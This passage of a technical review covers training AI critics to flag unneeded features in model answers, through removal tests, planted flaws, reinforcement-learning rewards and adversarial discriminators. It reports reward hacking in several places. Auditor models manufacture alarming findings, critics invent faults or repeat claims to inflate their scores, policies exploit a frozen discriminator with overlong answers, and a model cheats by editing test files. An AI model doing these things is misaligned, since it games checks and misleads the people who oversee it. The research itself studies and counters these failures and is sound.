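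Antislop also includes something close to an automatic swap test. When the model writes a listed phrase, a program goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and has the model choose again. A "soft ban" allows the phrase if the model has no plausible alternative. Suppose a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.0005. The ban divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, and the program excludes words less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so "tapestry" stays. At a stronger setting, the soft ban removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary writing and still let the model use them when the prompt required them.

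The soft ban uses the model's confidence to decide whether a word is necessary, so it works well for "tapestry" in an essay on tapestries. But an ingrained tic can have the same probabilities as a necessary word. If training has pushed "lighthouse" to 0.99 and "anchor" to 0.0005, the soft ban will allow "lighthouse" as if the task required it. A critic with a separate standard is most useful for catching these habits.

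At full strength, the method blocked every pattern on lists of up to 8,000, and GPT-5, acting as judge, scored the writing slightly higher in quality. This is good evidence that most of the patterns were unnecessary as a group, though a human panel might disagree with GPT-5, and an average cannot show that each pattern was unnecessary where it appeared. The constant backtracking also reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

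### Hard cases

Some useful features fail a simple removal test. A safety caveat, for instance, helps only a few readers. Suppose a warning about mixing a medicine with alcohol matters to one reader in 200. A panel of 100 raters has a 61% chance of including no such reader, and everyone on it may prefer the shorter answer. The raters should therefore judge the caveat on behalf of the person it protects and consider how serious the harm would be. Preferably, one of them should be a pharmacist. Advice to see a financial adviser would still fail this test if it were added to a definition of compound interest.

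The test can also go wrong when features are redundant. Instructions for a medicine may give the dose at the top and repeat it beside the step where the reader needs it. Deleting either mention does little harm, so the test marks each one as unnecessary, but deleting both leaves the reader without the dose. An editor has to test related features together as well as one at a time. Measuring whether people can carry out the instructions also helps, because a rater who reads the text once from start to finish has little use for the repeated dose.

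Defensive code, which guards against errors that may never happen, has the same problem as the caveat. If a developer deletes a check for empty files, every test may still pass simply because none of them uses an empty file. A fair removal test would run the program on malformed inputs and trace whether the check can ever be triggered. If another part of the program already rejects empty files, the check is unnecessary for now, but maintainers may still want it in case that part changes.

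When raters split evenly between versions with and without a friendly opening, either nobody cares much or some readers like it and others find it irritating. The number of ties helps to distinguish these cases. If most raters call a tie, the opening is unnecessary but harmless. If few do, whether to include it depends on the reader, so the critic needs information about the reader.

Stylistic features can be real improvements, and treating them as faults can make a reward model disagree with people more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to penalize each of their five surface features. Agreement with people improved for length, jargon and vagueness, but for lists, which people also like, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Style also has a cumulative effect, so an essay may lose nothing when an editor removes any one of its jokes but become dull if the editor removes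 them all.

A creative piece could lose almost any detail and still meet the request, so the removal test mostly measures taste. Creative work is a large category. Jiang and colleagues classed 58% of the open-ended queries in their collection as creative writing. The swap test is more useful here. A heroine needs a name, and "Elara" is as good as "Nadia", so no single story is at fault, but using "Elara" again in the next story is evidence of a habit.

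### Who decides, and how far raters agree

The user's request determines part of what a task needs. The developer's standing instructions can add to it, as the Nerdy prompt did by calling for playful language. Raters have to fill in whatever these leave out. They should write down what the request calls for before they see the answer, because it is easy to think of a reason for a feature, such as a lighthouse, once they have seen it.

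In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), trained writers made 8,035 edits to passages by three language models and sorted the edits into seven categories. These included clichés and unnecessary exposition, but also a lack of specific detail, which the writers usually fixed by making the text longer. The edits could supply many examples of cuts. But the writers scored the passages before and after their own edits, so blind raters would have to confirm that the cuts were improvements.

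*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such experts agree. Three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries, marked the faulty passages and said whether each text was slop overall. In the articles, 64–80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's. The editors hardly agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can look too low when one label is rare, but a measure that allows for this was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

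The high overlap is partly luck, since editors who mark a lot of text will often mark the same places, but the contrast still favours labelling specific passages over whole answers. On the alternative measure, agreement was 0.55 on whether a text had too little substance for its length and only 0.24 on whether it contained irrelevant material. Raters may therefore answer "does this sentence add information?" more consistently than "is this sentence relevant?" Standards also varied with the type of text. Irrelevance and poor tone helped predict a verdict of slop for news articles, while factual errors and bad structure were the strongest predictors for the search answers.

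Language models were poor substitutes for the copy-editors. GPT-5, a 2025 model, used the same guide and labelled 8% of the texts as slop. The copy-editors labelled 34%, and GPT-5 caught only 12% of those. Newer models may do better, but a developer should check them against human verdicts before letting them label a critic's training data.

One way to handle disagreement among raters is to keep only the factors that influence all of them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover these shared factors under certain mathematical assumptions. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, the learner keeps accuracy and clarity. This identifies the true standard only if every rater responds to everything that matters and no irrelevant factor sways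 them all. The method will count a confident tone as part of quality if it impresses every rater, and will drop a warning if only one rater, such as a pharmacist, sees why it matters.

It is safer to train the critic on labels that preserve disagreement among raters. If seven out of ten raters see no loss when the lighthouse is removed, the critic can learn to give a probability of 0.7 that the lighthouse is unnecessary. Where experts and ordinary readers disagree, as they may over the warning, the developer can store their judgments separately and decide whose should count for each kind of task.

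## Training a critic on known and planted flaws

Labels from the removal and swap tests take a lot of work to produce, because each one needs an editor and several raters, and they cover only features that appear in the collected answers. Researchers who train critics for other jobs, mostly reviewing code and mathematics, have used four sources of supervision: people's comparisons, flaws that the trainers planted themselves, the results of acting on a criticism, and another model that checks the critic's claims. A critic for needless features can use all four, but critics trained with several of these sources have also learned to invent faults.

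### Human comparisons

The formula that turns a reward model's scores into preference odds also works for a critic. Suppose the critic gives each answer a score s for being free of needless features, and raters favour the version of an answer without the lighthouse. Training then reduces the pairwise logistic loss, −log σ(s(without) − s(with)). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the version without the lighthouse scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The slope of the loss is about seven times as steep when that version scores two points lower as when it scores two points higher, so training concentrates on the pairs that the critic ranks wrongly.

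The question raters answer matters more than the formula. If they choose the better answer, versions with and without a harmless lighthouse will tie, and the critic will learn to score them equally rather than flag the lighthouse. Raters should instead say which version contains more that the task did not call for.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to penalize surface features, they avoided ties by always labelling the version with the exaggerated feature as worse. Average disagreement with people fell by about seven percentage points, to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. A modest number of constructed pairs can therefore weaken a learned preference. But the retrained models still produce only a single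 score, and a developer can't determine from it what to remove.

One way to train a critic that writes its criticisms is to have raters compare several criticisms of the same answer, then use their choices to train a reward model for the critic. OpenAI did this for code in 2024 and found that raters needed to know what was wrong with the code before comparing the criticisms.

### Planting flaws on purpose

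*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Newer models have long overtaken CriticGPT, but the paper remains a detailed guide to planting flaws. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

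The same contractors then rated four criticisms of the altered code, three by models and one assembled from their own notes. They recorded whether each criticism caught the planted bug, missed another serious problem, invented a problem or included a nitpick. They also rated its overall quality. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that model.

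Contractors often disagreed about which criticism of unaltered code was better, and much of that code had no serious bug to find. They agreed more when the code had a known bug, which gave them something definite to look for. Critics that OpenAI trained without any altered code did much worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs (GPT-4, not people, did the scoring in that experiment). *OS-Oracle* (2025) supports the same conclusion for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A critic trained on synthetic wrong actions clearly beat one trained on mistakes GPT-4o had picked out, probably because some of GPT-4o's labels were wrong.

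Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. A critic trained on planted bugs in code can therefore find faults in other kinds of answer, though about three-quarters of the problems it reported here did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

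Many of CriticGPT's criticisms were wrong or trivial. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only if they are in a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged that ChatGPT's code would also accept a folder with a similar name. But it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which ignored "potential use-cases needing write". Acting on this criticism would add an option the user hadn't requested. A critic that looks for what is missing can therefore encourage unnecessary features, which a second critic should flag.

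CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and nitpicked less than ChatGPT did when prompted to review code, but it did both much more than human reviewers. The more claims a criticism made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, but also to include a false claim. OpenAI controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate criticisms and choosing the one with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each passage it commented on. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the first wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the second wins by 2.9 to 2.6. OpenAI could choose any point on the trade-off but did not know which would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited the critic's comments invented fewer problems than the critic did alone.

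Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. The contractors' bugs were more severe and harder to catch than those ChatGPT produced on its own, and CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Similarly, a critic trained on thousands of planted metaphors and no examples of redundant error handling may learn not to flag it.

Planting flaws can leave giveaways. If the inserted sentences are always slightly longer than their neighbours, a critic can detect them by length without learning whether a sentence is needed. OpenAI checked for giveaways by training classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, so an obvious giveaway was unlikely. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that a critic trained to tell a model's genuine reasoning from imitations learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps when it was smaller than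 the imitating model. It scored well on pairs held out from training but was useless for improving the imitations. The held-out pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so they presumably contained the same giveaways.

### Rewarding criticism that improves the answer

Trainers can judge a criticism by acting on it and checking whether it helps, instead of asking people to rate it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code with a method named CTRL. The critic reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program is correct. A second model, which stays fixed, revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

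Few random criticisms lead to a working program, so the critic first needs some idea of what useful criticism looks like. Xie and colleagues had a model write criticisms based on test results and trained the critic to produce the same criticisms without seeing those results. They then trained the critic further with GRPO.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the fixed model solved 7.9% of problems alone, 11.8% after one round of criticism and 16.2% after five. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, go from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds. *TraceForge* concluded that a critic should be at least as large as the model it judges, but this result suggests that size may matter less when the reward depends on tests that the critic cannot satisfy with a shortcut.

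During reinforcement learning, the critic's verdicts improved much less than the programs did. Xie and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the critic catches. Training the critic to imitate criticisms based on test results raised F1, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2% to 68.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1%.

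Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Critique-RL*. The reward depends on the other model's second answer, so a critic that calls a correct answer wrong still gets full reward if the other model ignores the critique and the answer stays correct. The critic also gets no reward for spotting a real mistake if the other model cannot fix it.

They tried three versions of the reward on school mathematics problems. The first rewarded a correct second answer, and the second rewarded a change in correctness. Both produced overcautious critics that encouraged the other model to keep its answers. The third gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one, and it produced aggressive critics that caused more correct answers to be changed to wrong ones. Under every version, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other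 kind.

Their solution has two stages. First, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict matches the answer key. Then it also earns a reward for successful revisions, while a smaller verdict reward and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic preserve its judgment. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the MATH benchmark, the results were:

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
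|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL without verdict terms in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

CTRL's and Critique-RL's scores differ by 2.5 points for answers but by 13.5 points for verdicts. A developer who plans to act on the flags would notice the larger gap, though one who only wants better answers might not.

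*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers another reason to reward verdicts directly. One experiment rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether a solution was right. In another, the critic had to convince a language model judge of the correct verdict, and the critic learned slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade, but the paper does not establish the cause.

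Needless features can't be checked by running tests, and rewarding a critic for improving the answer can miss them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended tasks in which a judge gives 1 if the revised answer is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. Removing an unnecessary feature may leave the answer only as good as before, in which case a correct flag on the lighthouse would earn 0.5, the same as a useless remark. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm, treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral. This discourages generic comments, but it would also give no credit for flagging a harmless lighthouse.

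A critic can also get credit for a false flag. The model may delete a useful sentence because the critic flagged it, but fix a clumsy one in the same revision, so the answer improves overall. The *Co-Evolving* paper addresses this with a judge that sees both answers and the criticism, and gives a joint score based on whether the criticism targeted a real weakness and whether that aspect improved.

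A better way to reward the critic would be to have an editor delete only the flagged passage, then give full reward if blind raters find the answer no worse. By itself, this would reward the critic for flagging every dispensable "also" and "indeed". The reward should therefore count only passages that the trainers planted or that raters, reading without the critic's help, marked as worth removing.

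### Checking the critic's own claims

A critic rewarded for correct verdicts can still give wrong reasons for them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults, then scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. Its reward in training was 1 minus the distance between its score and one given by experts. If the experts gave a proof 0 for a fatal error in step four, a verifier that gave it 0 for an imaginary error in step two would still earn full reward.

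Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults they described existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, the score still earns 1, but the analysis earns 0 for the imaginary error, so the total reward is 0. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier assigned those grades and was also used to set the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

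The same checks allowed DeepSeek to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each analysis that reported a fault several times, with the result decided by vote. A proof got the lowest score any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score were confirmed, and it got 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements. The method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has since used meta-verification to evaluate verifiers, by comparing their claims with known errors and counting the false claims.

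Critics give unsound reasons more often when the verdict has only two possible values, because they can guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that criticise two answers and then choose the better one. Even when strong models chose correctly, their criticisms were often flawed, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some criticisms were false, and others were nitpicks that missed the main fault. A flag is also a yes-or-no verdict, so a critic for needless features can guess too.

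Checking a criticism is much easier with a reference. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a criticism was sound 73% of the time when asked directly, and 92% of the time using a method that compared the criticism's main points with those of a human-written one. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is large for both models. For planted features, the trainers' note of what they inserted can serve as the reference.

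Wang and colleagues then rewarded critics for agreeing with human criticisms. The first reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made, so the critic learned to produce too many criticisms. If the human makes two points and the critic makes ten, including both of those, its recall is 1.0. The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. In this example, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. A critic that makes two points and matches one of the human's gets a higher F1 of 0.5.

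During longer training, the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its outputs grew very long and its reward for agreement rose, while its choices between answers got worse. The model measuring agreement probably counted each repetition as another match. If the critic makes one correct point three times and one wrong point once, three of its four points are counted as correct. Precision rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and F1 from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the critic has found nothing new. The researchers then had the measuring model check for repeated arguments first. Critics trained with the agreement reward outperformed otherwise identical critics trained only on correct choices, with an average accuracy of 64.8% against 61.6% across seven benchmarks.

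A trained or carefully prompted checker can still often be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks each claim in an answer and sends the ones it rejects back for correction. The number of answers with real errors fell from 284 to 32, but fewer than half of the rejected claims were false, and the corrections introduced a third of the remaining errors. In 113 cases, an audit found that two verifiers had both wrongly rejected a claim, so agreement between two critics does not replace checking a sample of flags against human judgments.

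### Auditors that manufactured findings

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as a critic that questions another model instead of reading finished answers. This auditor questions the target model in many scenarios to discover whether it has a hidden behaviour. The researchers planted each behaviour in the target's system prompt, so they knew what the auditor should find.

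They began with two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately. The first, from the open-source auditing tool Petri, measured how concerning the behaviour of ordinary production models appeared. The second was a pass or fail on targets with planted behaviours. The auditors exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they had not established. Under the first reward, many investigations failed outright or became attempts to pressure the target into confessing. Under the second, the auditors became aggressive and manipulative.

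Pairwise rewards were more robust. A judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and picked the better one. This probably helps because the judge weighs an invented finding against a real one about the same target, and because an auditor gains nothing from a scenario that would look alarming regardless.

Comparison did not prevent false alarms, because an auditor trained only on targets with planted behaviours can accuse every target and always be right. Rosu and Wang therefore mixed in benign targets with no planted behaviour, and found that this was necessary to keep false alarms low. In the best version, this calibration training made up half of each batch. After three passes through the training data, the auditor matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on the overall score and beat it on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false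 alarms. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus, although no reward targeted realism.

The improvement also carried over to a different set of tools and to AuditBench, a harder set of targets whose hidden behaviours come from fine-tuning. To see what the auditors had learned, the researchers grouped 81,000 transcripts by strategy. The best auditors ran controlled experiments, changing the framing or the scenario and treating each reply as evidence. A critic for needless features could learn to work the same way. Before flagging the lighthouse, it could imagine the answer without it or with an anchor instead.

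### A proposed dataset

No published dataset exists for training a critic to find features that a task does not call for, so what follows is an untested proposal that combines the methods above.

The trainers start with varied prompts and answers that human editors have stripped of anything removable. Ordinary model answers would be a poor starting point, because they already contain habits that the labels would treat as clean. The trainers then make several versions of each example. For a question about emergency funds, they might look like this:

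| Version | What the trainers do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | Leave the edited answer alone | No flag |
| Needless feature | Insert a comparison with a lighthouse | Flag the lighthouse |
| Needed feature | Insert the lighthouse and change the prompt to ask for an analogy | No flag |
| Distinctive style | Rewrite the answer in short, dry sentences | No flag |
| Neutral edit | Reword the sentence where the lighthouse would have gone | No flag |

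Each inserted feature comes with a note that marks the passage and explains why the task does not need the feature. Because an inserted feature can still be useful, blind raters then repeat the removal test. The label is the share of raters who see no loss when the feature is removed.

The version with a needed feature prevents the critic from learning a list of banned images, since a lighthouse that is wrong under one prompt can be right under another. The distinctive style teaches the critic not to flag a feature just because it is unusual. Every answer has some tone, so a dry tone is no more removable than a warm one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into a prompt for finding flaws that a reward model favours. The prompt tells the model that is looking for flaws to leave neutral style off its list, and allows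 the list to be empty.

A critic that merely detects editing will flag the neutral edit too, so signs of editing alone no longer give away the planted flaw. The trainers can also give a small classifier the answers without the prompts and see whether it can tell the needless lighthouses from the needed ones. It should fail, because the answers are otherwise identical. If it succeeds, the two sets differ in some accidental way that the trainers should fix.

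With five versions of each of 3,000 prompts, the dataset has 15,000 examples, and only a fifth of them contain something to flag. The trainers can sample that fifth more often until it makes up half of each batch, the balance that worked for Rosu and Wang. *LEDGE* (2026) trained an image critic on a larger share of faulty examples, with 1,339 faulty images and 191 correct ones, which it labelled "KEEP". Needless features may be much rarer in ordinary use than in either mix, so a developer would have to set the threshold for acting on a flag separately.

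The critic can first learn to imitate the trainers' notes and then train by reinforcement learning. It should give its probability before its written criticism. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that in 12 of 16 settings, the best policies came from training with judges that gave their verdict first, perhaps because a mistaken criticism can distort the verdict that follows it.

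DeepSeek's reward formula, 1 minus the distance from the correct score, suits a verifier that chooses among three scores, but it encourages overconfidence in a critic that gives a probability if each label is a single rater's yes or no. Suppose 70% of raters would call a feature unnecessary. A critic that answers 0.7 gets 0.7 from those raters and 0.3 from the others, an average of 0.58, while a critic that answers 1 averages 0.70. Squaring the distance raises the average for answering 0.7 to 0.79 and leaves the average for answering 1 at 0.70, so the accurate answer gets the higher reward. The trainers can multiply this reward by a check that the criticism identifies the planted passage and makes no other claims, counting repeated claims only once.

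Finally, the trainers divide the features into families, such as decorative images, flattery, repeated caveats, needless ingredients and redundant error handling, and keep some families out of training. If the critic is trained on lighthouses and tested on anchors, a high score may show only that it recognises decorative images. If it catches 90% of needless features from the training families and 55% from the held-out ones, with the same false alarm rate, the 55% is the better guide to how well it will catch a habit that nobody has noticed yet.

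*PAIR* (2026) provides some evidence that detectors can find types of error they were not trained on. It trained a detector of planted errors in AI agents' work on three of four error types and tested it on the fourth. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty example above a random sound one, was at most 0.025 lower than with training on all four types, and at most 0.032 lower when two types were left out. Two of the test sets had only 22 and 10 faulty examples. Unnecessary features may also have less in common than these errors did, since flattery and redundant error handling share little beyond being unrequested.

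Inserted features will still be cruder than real habits, which a model weaves into its answers. Some examples should therefore come from models that trainers have fine-tuned to have a habit, as Zhao and colleagues did with goblins. The final test should use natural habits that developers have already traced to their cause. For instance, OpenAI could run the critic on the original goblin answers, provided that the critic's training data contained no goblins or other stray creatures.

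## Training a critic against a model that adapts to it

A critic trained on a fixed dataset learns to detect only the habits in that dataset. Once its flags affect the reward, the policy may replace a penalized habit with a new one. If the critic penalizes lighthouse metaphors, the policy may start comparing emergency funds to anchors. Researchers have therefore trained critics and policies together, so that the critic can learn to detect new habits as they appear. In one approach, a discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs. RLAC's critic names one likely fault for an external checker to confirm. Adversarial Reward Auditing trains a detector against a model that searches for ways to exploit the reward. None of these methods was designed to find needless features, so each needs changes before it can do so.

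### How a discriminator scores an output

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers by human writers and 1,000 by the policy to the same finance questions. The discriminator takes an answer and outputs D, the probability that it came from the human reference set. If 2% of the human answers and 18% of the policy's mention a lighthouse, then 20 human answers and 180 policy answers mention one. For an answer with a lighthouse and no other clues, the best estimate is therefore 20 out of 200, or 0.10.

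The general formula follows from the training objective. Suppose the reference produces an output with probability p_ref and the policy produces it with probability p_policy. When the discriminator sees equal numbers of outputs from each source, training chooses its score D for that output to maximize p_ref log D + p_policy log(1 − D). Setting the derivative, p_ref/D − p_policy/(1 − D), to zero gives D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_policy). *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) derives the same result from Bayes' rule, with the labels reversed.

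The policy can then train with D as its reward. If the discriminator keeps learning, the reward changes as the lighthouse becomes rarer:

| Policy answers with a lighthouse | D for an answer with one | D for an answer without one |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

This reward reduces the model's use of the lighthouse only to the rate at which humans use it, whereas a ban would also remove it from answers where it is the right image.

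The formula isn't specific to lighthouses, so an ideal discriminator detects any regularity in the policy's outputs that the reference doesn't share, including those that a word search can't find. For example, if 60% of human shopping advice mentions the cheapest option but only 5% of the policy's does, an answer that leaves it out scores 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 0.30.

The same formula penalises real improvement. Suppose the human reference answers are correct 60% of the time and the policy's answers 90% of the time. A correct answer scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 0.40, while a wrong one scores 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80. A discriminator that can tell correct answers from wrong ones would therefore reward the policy for errors. Its score measures whether an output is typical of the reference, so it can substitute for a judgment of whether a feature is needed only when the reference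 is at least as good as the policy in every respect the discriminator can detect.

This method suits imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced it to that field in 2016, building on earlier work that trained generative models against discriminators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 survey, describes the ideal end point, where D is always 0.5 because nothing distinguishes the policy from the expert.

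### Discriminators as rewards for language models

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (November 2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone, without access to its internal probabilities. The discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the small model's response to the same prompt, and its score became the small model's reward. With GPT-4o as judge, the best of these models scored 52.1 and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses reproduced more of GPT-5-Chat's exact word sequences but scored 50.6. The discriminator therefore seems to have taught general style more than stock phrases.

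Using another model as the reference is risky for a developer who wants fewer tics, because the discriminator will reward that model's tics. A policy trained this way may also be less varied than its reference. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, the imitator concentrated on some of the outputs its teacher favoured instead of covering them all.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) addresses the problem of a discriminator penalizing a policy for improving. Its method, VARL, keeps the discriminator's score, D, if the output passes a separate check and sets it to 0 if it fails, so a typical but wrong answer scores 0. The discriminator only needs to compare the reference with policy outputs that passed, so a higher pass rate no longer counts against the policy.

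VARL was tested on bug fixing, with human fixes as the reference. A model trained only on test results produced working programs, but it rewrote the code from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. Most of the changes in such a rewrite are unnecessary, since a small edit would also fix the bug. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on tests alone, and kept the edits close in size to the human fixes. A policy trained on the discriminator alone also made small edits but didn't become more accurate.

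For stories, a language model judge replaced the tests. After training on the judge alone, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the judge alone, but its stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles. VARL needed no rule against ominous stories, because their frequency was enough to distinguish the model's stories from human ones.

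Damani and colleagues also used arithmetic puzzles that a model could cheat on by editing the test file. The cheating rate stayed above 96% in every version trained on the tests with an ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting model, or with no penalty. Under VARL it rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%. The researchers suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy. One in ten of the reference solutions also cheated, so in theory an ideal discriminator would have pulled the policy towards 10%. A developer shouldn't count on getting a lower rate than the theory predicts when the reference solutions contain the unwanted habit.

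### What the discriminator should see

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung in length during training. They got steadier results by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and showing the discriminator only the summaries. This works for judging a story's tone but not for catching an arbitrary detail such as a stray goblin, which a summary would probably leave out.

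Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator's input further. Their discriminator, PARED, takes as input eight numbers for each response, which cover its length, its mix of topics, and a language model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. It combines these with fixed weights, so a developer can read off what it rewards. But a discriminator that uses only predefined features cannot detect a habit that nobody has thought to define.

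The full text is probably the right input for a second critic, with the most obvious clues to its source removed. The developer can match the human and policy answers for length and strip their formatting before training. The critic will then have to distinguish them by some other difference, though not necessarily an important one.

### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

A discriminator's score is only meaningful for outputs like those it was trained on. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator on a fixed model's outputs, then using it as the reward without training it further. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the policy, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

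PARED demonstrates this in an experiment with a model already fine-tuned on the reference answers. The frozen discriminator gave positive weight to length, so longer answers tended to score higher. The policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the reference average was 532. The discriminator's AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a reference answer above one of the policy's, fell to 0.076, meaning it usually rated the policy's overlong answers as more typical of the reference than actual reference answers. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and the AUROC near 0.54.

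Refitting raised the share of comparisons that the policy won against the original model from 58.1% to 85.8%. But when Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the policy won 83.7% without refitting and 84.6% with it. Refitting had helped mainly because the policy was exploiting length. A developer who knew about that problem could have removed length by hand, but a second critic has to handle features that nobody has thought to remove.

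A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can forget features it used to penalize. Suppose it reduces the rate of lighthouses in the model's outputs from 18% to the human rate of 2%. Training on the latest outputs then no longer teaches it to penalize lighthouses, so they can return. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by drawing half of each discriminator batch from recent past outputs. If 18% of those past outputs contain a lighthouse, the rate in the mixed batch is 10%, and D for a lighthouse is 0.17 instead of 0.50.

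A discriminator that also trains on old outputs keeps penalizing a habit after the policy has corrected it. Ma and colleagues prove that old outputs make the reward more accurate only if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they add. The team kept 4,096 past comparisons, enough for 16 training steps, so the penalty for an old habit soon fades. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times without the old outputs. Across two policies and three judges, average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points.

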